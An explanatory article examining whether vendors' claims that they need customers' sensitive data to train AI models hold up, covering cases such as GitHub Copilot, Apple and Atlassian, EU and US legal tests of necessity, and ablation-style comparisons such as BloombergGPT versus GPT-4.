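# Evaluating claims that sensitive data is necessary to train or improve an AI model

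## What vendors claim and what "necessary" can mean

Companies that sell AI systems often ask customers for permission to improve those systems with the customers' own records, such as patient notes, support tickets, source code, voice recordings or, in government work, classified files. These are all sensitive operational data, meaning data that comes from the real activity of an organisation or person and could do harm if exposed. Vendors usually justify the request with a necessity claim, which is a statement that they cannot train or improve the model for some stated purpose without the data. Customers encounter these claims in contract negotiations and on settings screens, and regulators encounter them when a vendor has to defend what it collected. A necessity claim contains several assertions, and some of them can be true while others are false.

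GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, made such a claim in March 2026. It announced that from 24 April it would train its models on users' inputs and outputs in the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, along with code snippets and surrounding context, unless users opted out. The company wrote that the future of AI-assisted development "depends on real-world interaction data". Yet it built its first models from public data and hand-crafted code samples, and it promised that users who opted out would keep the features they had.

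GitHub and similar vendors have at stake the quality of their product and their position against competitors who may have more data. Customers risk disclosure, among other things. Venable's *Contracting for AI Model Training* (2026), a guide from a US law firm, warns that a model can reproduce confidential training data when prompted. Customers can also lose something even if no name or document leaks. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, a post on a technology-law blog, imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI provider twenty years of equipment-failure records, quality reports and troubleshooting playbooks. Even after the provider removes employee names and serial numbers, the system can learn which failures the manufacturer worries about and which repairs worked. Morgan Lewis' *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models*, another law firm's guide, adds that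 a company may still own its raw data while the vendor indefinitely keeps a model that has learned from it.

### How records reach a model

A vendor can do at least five things with a customer's records, and only three of them change the model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, teaches it general patterns from an enormous body of text, code or images. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Learning from feedback trains a model on people's reactions to its output. For Copilot, GitHub lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the suggestions that a programmer accepted or modified.

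Evaluation and retrieval don't change the model's parameters. In evaluation, the vendor runs the model on sample cases and scores the results. In retrieval, the system adds documents to the model's input when the model generates an answer.

Take a support assistant that has to answer questions about one company's refund rules. It cannot do that without access to the rules, so a vendor who says "we need your data to make it work" is right, and what the vendor needs is retrieval. The vendor may also be right that it cannot know how the assistant copes with that company's tickets until it has tried some of them, which is evaluation. Neither is a reason to train on the tickets. (Evaluation has a leak of its own: a vendor that keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same test cases has in effect let those cases shape the model.)

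Settings and contract wording, rather than engineering, often determine whether data retrieved for a model can also be used to train it. GitHub says that Copilot processes code from a private repository while its owner is working there and requires this data to run the service, but that the same data could be used for training unless the user opts out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), a help page for consumer users of the Claude models, raw content that Claude reaches through a connector such as Google Drive is not used for training, but text that a user copies from the same file into the chat can be if the user has allowed training. Venable points out that a contract clause letting a vendor process data to "improve" its services may authorise training without mentioning it.

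### Five premises

A claim that training requires a customer's data holds only if all of the following do:

1. The model falls short on a defined task.
2. This data would improve the model on that task by a margin that matters.
3. The vendor needs as much of the data as it is asking for.
4. Training cannot go ahead unless the customer hands the data over.
5. No less sensitive data would do as well.

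GitHub's announcement meets some items on the list better than others. GitHub gives aims, such as more secure suggestions and catching bugs before release, but doesn't identify a task on which its present models perform too poorly. Its evidence of a gain is better, because it comes from a trial of the right kind of data on the right kind of product. Over the previous year, GitHub had trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees and had seen "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. However, it gives no figures, and an acceptance rate measures how often programmers keep suggestions, not how often the suggestions are correct.

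The announcement covers every user of three plans who does not object, but it does not estimate how many users would be enough. It also does not discuss training methods that would leave the data with its owners. The gain it reports partly undermines the case that less sensitive data would not be enough, because that gain came from the company's own staff, whose data it can use without asking the public. GitHub says outside developers would bring a more diverse range of uses. That is plausible, since Microsoft's engineers presumably do not write the same code in the same way as students or small web agencies. But GitHub did not publish the relevant number, which is how much the outside data improves a model that already has the staff data.

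### Four readings of "necessary"

Even with the premises laid out, "need" can mean very different things. Necessity has its own meaning in data-protection law and at least four meanings in ordinary commercial speech. Suppose the provider in Brown's example sells an assistant that helps technicians diagnose faults, and tells the manufacturer that it needs all twenty years of records to train the assistant.

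The provider might mean that the assistant cannot be built without the records. This is the strongest reading and the easiest to refute, because a single working system built without the data is enough. The assistant may well need some access to the records, since no public manual will include the fact that a certain rattle on line three comes two days before a bearing fails. But it could look that up in the manufacturer's files when a technician asks, so needing access does not show that the model must be trained on the records.

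A more modest provider would claim only that the assistant performs worse without training on the records. Perhaps the trained version notices warning signs that no technician thought to ask about. If it catches 84 of 100 past failures and the version with retrieval alone catches 80, the manufacturer can weigh the four extra failures caught, and what a stopped production line costs, against what it gives up by allowing the training. This claim can be measured, and the manufacturer could reasonably decide that the improvement isn't worth it.

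The provider might instead mean that any other way is slower or more expensive. It could run machines to failure on a test bench, pay retired engineers to write up cases, or license records from a company willing to sell. A small firm may be unable to afford these alternatives, which makes them impossible for that firm in practice. For a large firm, the question is mostly who pays, and a customer who hands over records for nothing is subsidising the provider's development.

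Last, the records may simply be commercially useful to the provider. It could sell a model trained on this manufacturer's failures to the manufacturer's rivals, and it would gain whether or not the manufacturer's own assistant improved.

Usefulness in this sense now has a market price. Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reported that in August Google won the bankruptcy auction of about 100 million of the airline's emails and 500 million Teams chats, along with documents and other business data. A third party was to remove personal information first. The next bidder, the hiring platform Mercor, had offered $7.5 million. *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (Novaknown, 2026) put the price at roughly 1.7 cents a message and noted on 11 November that the sale still needed the judge's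 approval. Google's spokesperson said the data "can be helpful" in improving its products and models, a modest claim that is probably accurate. The bids are good evidence that both companies expected to gain from the data, but they don't show that the companies' models could not work without it.

Apple's case shows the difference between "impossible" and "worse" more clearly than the invented factory does. In June 2026 Apple presented a new generation of models and said it had not trained them on its users' private personal data or interactions. It used public, licensed and open-source data, data from dedicated studies, and synthetic data, which is artificial data that a model or program generates to stand in for real records. In side-by-side comparisons on general text tasks, Apple's graders preferred the new main server model on 64.7 percent of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7 percent.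 So a company can build a capable general assistant without users' conversations, at least if it has Apple's budget and Google's help. The comparison doesn't show how much better the models would have been with those conversations, because Apple did not report results for an otherwise identical model trained on them.

MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training* found that at the end of August Apple added an exception to its promise, for users who explicitly choose to help improve the models. The setup screen for its new Siri now asks for that permission. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quotes Chance Miller of 9to5Mac, who points out that Apple is collecting the same kinds of data as before from people who agree, but now also trains its foundation models on them. Apple could not now argue that progress without the data was impossible, so the natural interpretation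 is that it expects worse, slower or more expensive progress without it.

### One customer's share and the pool

A vendor may need a pool of records without needing any particular customer's contribution to it. Let V(S) be a model's performance after training on the records of a set of customers S, and let N be the set of all the vendor's customers. The data is collectively necessary if V(N) is much higher than V(∅), the performance with nobody's records. Customer i's data is individually necessary only if V(N) is much higher than V(N without i). If ten thousand customers all file similar tickets, the collective gap can be large while each individual gap is close to zero, because the other customers' records contain the same patterns.

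Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI*, a guide for customers of the company's workplace software (Jira for tracking tasks, Confluence for shared documents), describes a pool of this sort. Atlassian already used customers' data to improve each customer's own experience. Under a policy that, as Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* confirm, took effect on 17 August 2026, it also uses the data to improve its products for all customers. Administrators on any plan can refuse to contribute in-app data, such as the text of pages and task descriptions. Only organisations on the Enterprise plan can refuse to contribute metadata, which includes statistical features of that content and phrases common to many customers.

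Those rules suggest that Atlassian can do without any single Enterprise customer's data. They do not show that it could do without the data of all Enterprise customers, or of all customers on every plan. A vendor therefore cannot argue that it needs a particular customer's data because it needs a pool, and a customer who proves that its own share is dispensable has not proved that the pool is. A company negotiating its own contract is deciding about V(N without i). A regulator reviewing the whole programme has to consider V(∅) and the cases in between, where some customers agree and the vendor can use only their data.

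The remaining argument for a single customer to contribute is about fair shares. If every customer refuses because no single refusal matters, the pool is empty and the product is worse for all of them. That is a respectable reason to contribute, but it appeals to reciprocity and should not be presented as a technical requirement.

### The vendors' best case

The case for pooling customer data is strongest where the events that matter are rare. An attack that hits one company in a thousand each year would reach a given company about once in a thousand years, so that company's own logs would probably contain no example for a detector to learn from. A security vendor with 50,000 clients would see about fifty such attacks a year. Tibbetts and Dwyer, two lawyers at the firm Greenberg Traurig, base their defence of training on cybersecurity in *Is It Ever Okay for AI Providers to Train*. They argue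 that security companies were among the earliest users of machine learning, and that a vendor without the right to train on threat data probably could not stop attacks as effectively. Some products work by correlating threat data from many sources, so the vendor may be unable to promise a customer that its data will be excluded.

The argument is broadly sound, but the article includes no measurements, and correlating data across clients does not always involve training. A system can check a suspicious address against a shared list without updating its model. The client still has to send data off-site, but much less of it, and for a purpose other than training.

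Rarity also explains an exception in Anthropic's consumer rules. Anthropic says it may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user never agreed to training. Abuse is presumably a small part of ordinary traffic, and abusers have good reason to change their methods. Atlassian, by contrast, protects confidentiality by leaving out of its common patterns any data that occurs rarely and may be unique to one organisation. That is sensible privacy practice, but it means that the case for using this part of the pool has to rest on what customers have in common, not on rare events.

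Vendors can also fairly point to the value of real usage data. Professional prompt writers tend to write tidy prompts, and a hand-made data set will not easily reproduce half-finished functions, misleading file names or cases where a programmer accepts a suggestion and then rewrites its last line. Corrections are especially valuable because they pair a model's mistake with the right answer. Tibbetts and Dwyer compare a right to train on corrections to the feedback clauses long found in technology contracts, provided that the contract defines a correction narrowly enough.

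Vendors also cite the benefit to other users. Anthropic told users in its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that sharing their chats would help it detect harmful content more accurately, flag fewer harmless conversations, and build better models for all users. Conversely, Venable says that a model which never trains on customer data does not improve over time. That is true of a frozen model, but a vendor can replace it with a newer one trained on other data, as Apple did. The benefit is also shared more widely than the burden, because Anthropic's update excluded its commercial, government and education services, whose customers stand to gain from better Claude models without contributing any conversations.

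Tibbetts and Dwyer defend only some of what vendors ask for. They note that many security companies now add features that run on separate large language models and make the product more pleasant to use. These features are not necessary to the security service, so a customer can judge them separately. Similarly, Tibbetts and Dwyer would let the vendor of an invoice-processing tool train on how invoices move from desk to desk, but not on the invoices themselves if those show competitive prices.

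## What the law demands of a claim of necessity

A customer negotiating over its own trade secrets can accept or reject a necessity claim for any reason. When the records are about people, regulators and courts apply tests, some much stricter than others. The most developed test is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, so it doesn't apply to a factory's records of bearing failures unless they include the technicians' names.

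Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground, such as consent, for anything it does with personal data. Vendors that train on people's data without asking first usually rely on Article 6(1)(f), which permits processing that is necessary for a company's "legitimate interests" unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) at the Irish regulator's request to explain how this ground applies to AI. The opinion is guidance for regulators and does not bind courts, but the Board based it largely on court judgments.

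### The legitimate-interest test

The company first has to name an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. This requirement is easy to meet. The EDPB gives a conversational assistant, fraud detection and better threat detection as examples, so a cybersecurity vendor would meet it. A bare wish to "improve our services" is weaker, because the EDPB tells regulators to expect some detail about what kind of model the company is building and what the model will do.

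The company must then show that the processing is necessary for that interest. Finally, it must balance the interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people in the data, and it can fail this step even if the processing is necessary. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook combining data on its users from many sources, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing and its effect on them.

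The middle step, necessity, requires that the processing allow the company to achieve its purpose and that there be no less intrusive way to achieve it. A vendor that has run a trial can offer the results as evidence on the first point, as GitHub does with the data from Microsoft's staff. The second point is harder to show. In the clearest case, the Board says that using personal data is not necessary if a model that involves no personal data could also do the job.

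### How good does the alternative have to be?

Most disputes are about alternatives that work, but less well. According to the GDPR's preamble, companies should process personal data only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means", and the word "reasonably" leaves some room for cost and delay. In the Meta case the Court looked for less restrictive means that would work "just as effectively", and the EDPB uses the same phrase. Suppose a vendor's fraud detector catches 84 of 100 frauds when trained on customers' payment records, and 80 when trained on anonymised ones. The anonymised records are less effective, so the vendor passes under the "just as effectively" wording.

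Miguel Poiares Maduro, then one of the Court's legal advisers, had proposed a tougher test in 2008. The case was brought by Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany who objected to the country's central register of foreign residents. Maduro thought the register was unnecessary if a less intrusive system could "perform adequately", even if the register was more effective or convenient. On his test, a detector that catches 80 frauds might well make the payment records unnecessary.

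The Court, however, held that a central register could be necessary if it helped officials apply the residence rules more effectively and contained only the data they needed for that. It did not accept that statistics required named records, because statisticians can work from anonymous information. That part of the judgment may matter more for AI, because a developer, like a statistician, usually wants general patterns rather than information about particular people. But a developer can fairly object that support tickets and medical notes are much harder to anonymise than the columns of a register.

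Both wordings exclude the weakest ordinary meaning of "necessary", which is that the data is commercially useful. Another of the Court's advisers, Athanasios Rantos, wrote in the Meta case that it is not enough for processing "merely to be of use to the controller" (whoever decides why and how to use the data). A company therefore could not satisfy a regulator that it needed someone's emails by showing how much it had bid for them.

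Taken literally, "just as effectively" favors vendors, since even a tiny measurable loss would disqualify an alternative. The balancing step partly corrects for this, because a tiny gain doesn't weigh much against the privacy of a million people. A vendor that wants to pass both steps should therefore report the size of its gain, not just that there was one.

### Volume, and the option of asking

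The EDPB tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data and to whether it is proportionate to the interest. It ties this to data minimisation, the principle in Article 5 of the GDPR that personal data must be limited to what its purpose requires. A vendor that has shown that 50,000 conversations improve its assistant hasn't yet justified taking 50 million. (Computer scientists have tried to turn the principle into a stopping rule for data collection, but the GDPR contains no formula.)

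Asking people for permission can be a less intrusive means. In a 2024 case, the Dutch lawn tennis association had passed its members' details to sponsors for money, and the Court pointed out that it could have told the members beforehand and asked their permission. The Board cites that passage when it notes that a company's alternatives may depend on whether it deals directly with the people in its data. AI vendors often do. Their best reply is that volunteers differ from everyone else, so a model trained only on volunteers would serve the others worse. A vendor can check whether this is true by comparing the two groups on a small sample. Apple's decision to ask its Siri users for permission suggests that at least one large company expects volunteers' data to be useful.

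The Board also accepts that technical safeguards that make people harder to identify, even if they fall short of full anonymisation, may help a company meet the necessity test. So a vendor that replaces names with codes and removes addresses before training is in a better position than one that trains on the raw text, though the GDPR still applies to both.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of showing necessity is on the company, not the regulator. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, and the EDPB expects it to make and document its legitimate-interest assessment before processing begins. The company therefore has to explain, for example, why synthetic data would not have worked.

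The company's burden gets heavier when someone objects. Article 21 lets people object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing that relies on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override that person's interests.

Businesses that only use a vendor's model also need to check how it was trained. If the vendor trained it unlawfully and it still contains personal data, regulators should consider whether the business made an appropriate check before deploying it, for instance on where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found an infringement. A customer that accepts a vendor's necessity claim without asking for evidence may therefore be taking on a risk of its own.

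### The AI Act's rule on bias

The GDPR treats data about health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters as "special categories." A company with a legitimate interest in using such data also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent.

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, adds a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias. A lender can't easily find out whether its model treats an ethnic minority worse without knowing who belongs to that minority. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the exception from Article 10(5) of the Act to Article 4a, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

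*Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, in its current wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to "exceptionally" use special categories of data, but only as far as is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Providers must meet six conditions on top of the GDPR. The first is that they cannot do the job effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". They must also limit re-use, secure the data, restrict and log access to it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Their records must explain why the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

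The comparison is subtly stricter than the one under legitimate interest, because an alternative has to be effective but nothing in the text requires it to be *just as* effective. A lender that could find and fix the bias with synthetic applicant data, even if a little less precisely, would probably have to use that data.

The amendment kept these conditions but opened the exception to many more companies. According to *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the earlier wording let a bank that scores mortgage applicants use the exception but excluded a dating app, because dating apps are not high-risk. The second paragraph of Article 4a now lets developers and users of other AI systems rely on it too, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The amending law, the European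 Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the example of tools that score people applying for public permits. A dating app that ranked members of one ethnic group lower might now qualify.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, lists special-category data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards. The safeguards in Article 4a are the same as before, so the more persuasive worry is that far more organisations can now hold lists of people's ethnicity or illnesses. The Article 4a exception does not cover a vendor that wants patients' ethnicity to improve its product in general, because that purpose is not about bias.

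### Proposals to change the GDPR

The EU may soon loosen the rule for ordinary personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c for the GDPR, which would let companies develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The member states, who negotiate through the Council, opposed the article in a compromise draft in April 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October they agreed a position that includes the article, now numbered 88bis.

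The proposed GDPR article on AI is not yet law. Cornelißen (2026), in the German analysis *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can start only after that. He says the article would write into the GDPR what many vendors already do on contested legal ground. Companies would still have to balance their interests against people's rights, as Article 6(1)(f) requires, and people could object to any AI processing, whatever its legal ground.

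noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from a privacy campaign group, offers a much darker account. It argues that the Council's text would make companies' interest in AI prevail automatically, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply to all processing and so add nothing. Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the structure of the law. If the new article rests on Article 6(1)(f), the word "necessary" comes with it, and a vendor would still have to show that no less intrusive means would do. But noyb has a point about practice, since a regulator may hesitate to reject a necessity claim for an activity that lawmakers have just singled out for approval. (noyb also lists Germany among the text's supporters. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, with Austria and Estonia.)

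The Council's position would also allow special categories of data to remain in a training set only incidentally, where the company had not set out to collect them. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. These provisions would not help a vendor that deliberately collects patient notes.

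White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also kept the existing definition of personal data, after regulators had objected to the Commission's plan to change it. According to Cornelißen, however, the Council added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a third party who cannot identify the people in it. An AI developer that buys coded records from a hospital and can't identify the patients would therefore not have to meet the necessity test. A vendor that processes the data on the hospital's behalf would still be subject to the GDPR.

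### Three American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so its tests of necessity come from industry-specific and state laws. For health records, the privacy rule issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they use, disclose or request to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. They may not use an entire medical record unless they can specifically justify it. The limit does not apply when a hospital shares records with a doctor for treatment, or when the patient has authorised the disclosure.

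The "minimum necessary" test limits how much patient data may be used. It takes the purpose as given and doesn't require anyone to show that synthetic records would have failed, so it can shrink a training set but not stop the training. A separate rule stops training more often. Under that rule, a contractor may generally use patient data only as its contract with the hospital allows, and mostly for the hospital's purposes rather than its own. Neither rule covers de-identified data.

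HIPAA also gives some weight to a necessity claim. A hospital may rely on a contractor's statement that it is asking for the minimum necessary data, if doing so is reasonable and the contractor is a professional who provides services to the hospital. This rule fits a lawyer or an accountant better than a software company that wants to train its own product, but vendors will probably invoke it.

The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, passed in 2024, has a much stricter test. A company may collect or process sensitive data, such as health information or ethnic origin, only where this is "strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service" that the consumer requested. This limit applies even if the consumer consents. For other personal data, the Act requires collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to what the consumer requested.

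Under the GDPR, the company chooses the purpose and must show that the data is necessary for it. Under Maryland law, the data must be necessary for what the consumer requested. Someone who downloads a sleep tracker has not requested a better model for the company's future customers, so a vendor could prove that her data improves the model and still fail to show necessity.

The Federal Trade Commission's children's privacy rule, as amended in 2025, requires online services that collect personal information from children under 13 to get separate parental consent before disclosing it to third parties, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. In explaining the rule, the Commission stated that disclosures to third parties to train or develop AI are not integral. Experimental evidence that the data is necessary for training would not change that. A company that trains its own model on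 children's data needs ordinary parental consent, but not this separate consent.

| Standard | Who carries the burden | Alternatives to consider | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, legitimate interest | The company | Any less intrusive means that would reasonably work just as well, including a model without personal data | Written assessment covering the purpose, the expected benefit, the volume and the alternatives |
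| AI Act, Article 4a | The company using the data | Any other data that would be effective, including synthetic or anonymised data | Recorded reasons why special-category data was strictly necessary and why other data would fail |
| HIPAA, "minimum necessary" | The hospital or contractor must make reasonable efforts; in a penalty hearing the government must prove the violation | Fewer records or fewer fields | Policies on access, and a specific justification for using whole records |
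| Maryland, sensitive data | The company must stay within the limit; the state's attorney general enforces it | Providing the requested service without the data | A direct link between the data and the service the consumer requested |
| FTC children's rule | The company must obtain the parent's consent | None for third-party AI training, which the Commission treats as not integral | A separate "yes" from the parent |

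### One app under all five

A hypothetical company makes an app that helps people with speech impairments practise at home. Its speech recogniser gets 30 percent of these users' words wrong, compared with 8 percent for other speakers. A trial version trained on 5,000 recordings from volunteers who gave explicit consent cut the error rate to 22 percent. The company now wants to train on all 400,000 recordings in its archive, without asking anyone else for consent.

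Under European law, the purpose is specific and the trial answers the first necessity question well. The company fails the second because it hasn't shown what the other 395,000 recordings would add, and it could ask the users for permission, since it has their email addresses. If the volunteers turned out to have mostly mild impairments, the company would have a real argument for more recordings of severe ones, but not for the whole archive. In any case, a legitimate interest would not be enough, because the recordings reveal a health condition. The company can lawfully continue as it began, with explicit consent.

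Article 4a could allow a little more. A gap between 30 and 8 percent looks like a bias that may harm disabled people, and the company might be able to use a limited set of recordings without consent to measure and reduce it. It would first have to test synthetic imitations of impaired speech and find them inadequate. It would also have to delete the recordings afterwards, so it could not save them for next year's model.

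In American law, the rules depend partly on how the user got the app. If a clinic supplied it, HIPAA probably applies. The company then needs a contract that allows the training, and using all the data it has is hard to justify as the "minimum necessary". De-identification is difficult here because HIPAA's list of identifiers to remove includes voice prints.

If a user in Maryland downloaded the app herself, the state law applies instead. Adapting the recogniser to her own voice would probably pass, because she asked for an app that understands her. Training the general model on her recordings would probably fail, even if she had agreed to it. The company could argue that someone who joins an improvement programme has requested that programme as a service, but this is a very broad reading of "requested". Consent that is enough in Germany may therefore not be enough in Maryland. If the user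 is nine years old, sending the recordings to an outside AI developer for training requires separate consent from a parent.

### Can any single record be necessary?

Vendors have a serious objection to strict tests of necessity. No single recording in a pool this large makes a noticeable difference to the recogniser, so if the law required each record to be necessary, the company would have to delete all 400,000, however much they improve the app together. No large model could pass such a test, however valuable it was.

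The objection is logically sound, but the GDPR does not seem to require each record to be necessary by itself. The EDPB asks regulators to assess a processing activity as a whole, including its "intended volume". In 2025 a court in Cologne accepted that Meta had no less intrusive way to train its AI that would work as well as using public posts, although no single post can have mattered much to the model.

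Judging the whole pool has the opposite fault. If a vendor needs one million conversations and takes a hundred million, the pool still passes, because a model trained on all of it beats a model trained on nothing. A sensible unit is in between, such as the second half of the data or a particular kind of record. A regulator can ask how much worse the model would perform without the messages that users sent to their doctors, or without everything older than a year. In Huber's case, the Court similarly looked at which kinds of data the register held.

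The argument from single records also weakens a vendor's position when a person objects under Article 21. The vendor must show compelling grounds for keeping that person's data, but by its own reasoning the model would be just as good without it. It may still have practical grounds, such as the cost of retraining a finished model, but these are much weaker if the objection comes before training starts.

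In Maryland the objection succeeds, at least for sensitive data. The state's test is tied to the service each consumer requested, and that service hardly ever depends on using her records to train a model for everyone. A strict reading would therefore rule out almost all such training, and vendors can reasonably complain that people with rare conditions would get worse products. But the legislature could have allowed sensitive uses with consent, as many other states do, and it chose a stricter rule, so it may have intended this result.

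## Whether private data makes a model better

A vendor who says that training requires customers' data assumes, among other things, that the data would improve the model enough to matter. Product announcements rarely show this, because a new version usually differs from the old one in several ways. The vendor may have started from a stronger general model, trained it longer, rewritten its instructions and added customers' records, then attributed the improvement to the records.

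An ablation isolates the effect of the disputed data. The developer trains two versions of a model, one with the data and one without it, and keeps everything else the same, including the starting model and the training method. The developer then scores both on examples that neither has seen.

The customer also needs to compare the vendor's model with the best model available without the disputed data. Suppose a vendor's tool for assigning billing codes to hospital visits is 72 percent accurate after training on patient notes, and an identical tool trained without them is 60 percent accurate. The notes improved the tool by 12 points, but if anyone can rent a general model that is 80 percent accurate, the hospital would be handing over its patients' notes for a worse product. The vendor's previous version is an even poorer baseline. If it was 50 percent accurate, the vendor could advertise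 a 22-point gain, even though 10 of those points had nothing to do with the notes.

Let a be the vendor's score without the data, b its score with the data, and g the best general model's score. The data's effect is b − a, but the customer's benefit is b − max(a, g). In the billing example, the effect is +12 and the benefit is −8.

A vendor may reply that it could train the general model on the notes too, and that this might raise its score from 80 to 85. That is a fair point, and the vendor can test it by training the general model with and without the notes. The best general model may also be too slow, too expensive or impossible to run inside the hospital's network. In that case, the right baseline is the best model that fits those limits, as long as the vendor states them before the test.

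### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In finance, the baseline for judging a specialist model has changed. In 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg trained a language model on documents it had gathered over about two decades. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) report in *BloombergGPT* that the corpus held 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text and 345 billion of general text. They argued, based on earlier specialist models, that "general models cannot replace them". Their 50-billion-parameter model beat the open general models of the time on most financial tasks, including one more than three times its size.

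The archive was less private than it sounds. Web pages that Bloomberg had crawled made up 42 percent of the whole corpus, and the company's own journalism and analysis made up 0.7 percent. Much of Bloomberg's contribution was selecting and cleaning the data.

Within months, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same public tests. The table shows scores out of 100 from their paper, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023). On each task, the prompts for BloombergGPT and GPT-4 contained the same number of worked examples. The last column gives the best result from a much smaller model trained on labelled examples of that one task.

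| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment about a specific aspect, in news and microblogs | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Chained questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

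GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, and by 33 points on the questions that needed arithmetic. BloombergGPT did better only at finding names. Bloomberg's archive probably contributed little to that result, because GPT-NeoX, an open general model less than half the size of BloombergGPT, scored 61.0 on the same task.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of Bloomberg's archive. GPT-4 was a different and probably much larger model, and its undisclosed training data may have included some of these public test questions. Bloomberg also had internal tests that were closer to its real work, but Li and colleagues could not run GPT-4 on them. Nobody published a score for a GPT-4 trained on the archive, so the archive may well have helped, but it helped less than moving from one general model to the next. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a rival open project, put the cost of training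 BloombergGPT at about $2.67 million.

The last column gives stronger support for training on domain data. The best model for finding names was a simple statistical one, which scored 82.7 after training on agreements similar to those in the test. The same type of model scored 17.2 after training on a general collection of text. This comparison is close to an ablation, and the difference is large. But the agreements were public filings with the US securities regulator, so the result is evidence that relevant data helps, not that private data does.

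### Medicine, law and finance since 2025

Newer studies have repeated the comparison with stronger models. Their results need careful reading because a "medical" model may have been trained on journal articles and exam questions but no patient records. Most of these studies also compare finished products from different developers, which differ in far more than their data.

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), which tested models on series of questions about patients' discharge summaries, comes closest to an ablation. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's open model Gemma, descends from the same pretrained model as the general version. The small MedGemma got 62.1 percent of the questions right, against 66.7 percent for the general Gemma of the same size. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma also scored below its general counterpart, which got 89.9 percent. The medical and general versions had different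 instruction training as well, so the medical text was not the only difference between them. The result for GPT-5.4, a general model, matters more for a claim that private data is necessary. It got 98.3 percent, so private data could add at most 1.7 points on that test.

Specialised medical AI has done better in other evaluations. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5 percent across psychiatric tasks, close to the much larger general models Gemini 2.5 Pro (80.2) and DeepSeek-R1 (80.4), and it beat nearly all general models at identifying specific disorders. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that physicians rated a specialised clinical tool as more accurate, more useful and better sourced than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on questions that clinicians had put to a live system. The paper credits "substantial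 engineering and customization" for the tool's performance, but it did not test what training on private data contributed. It also cites a recent study in which general tools beat specialised ones, including the same product.

Older studies of training on hospital notes had mixed results. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 models on three tasks and found that pretraining on clinical notes let small models match or beat much larger general ones. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) reported a smaller benefit than its researchers had hoped for. They suspected this was because they had trained on discharge summaries from hospital stays and then asked for notes on outpatient visits. Training on just the section about the patient's course in hospital worked better than training on the full summaries.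 A vendor can therefore have many real patient records that are poorly suited to its model's task.

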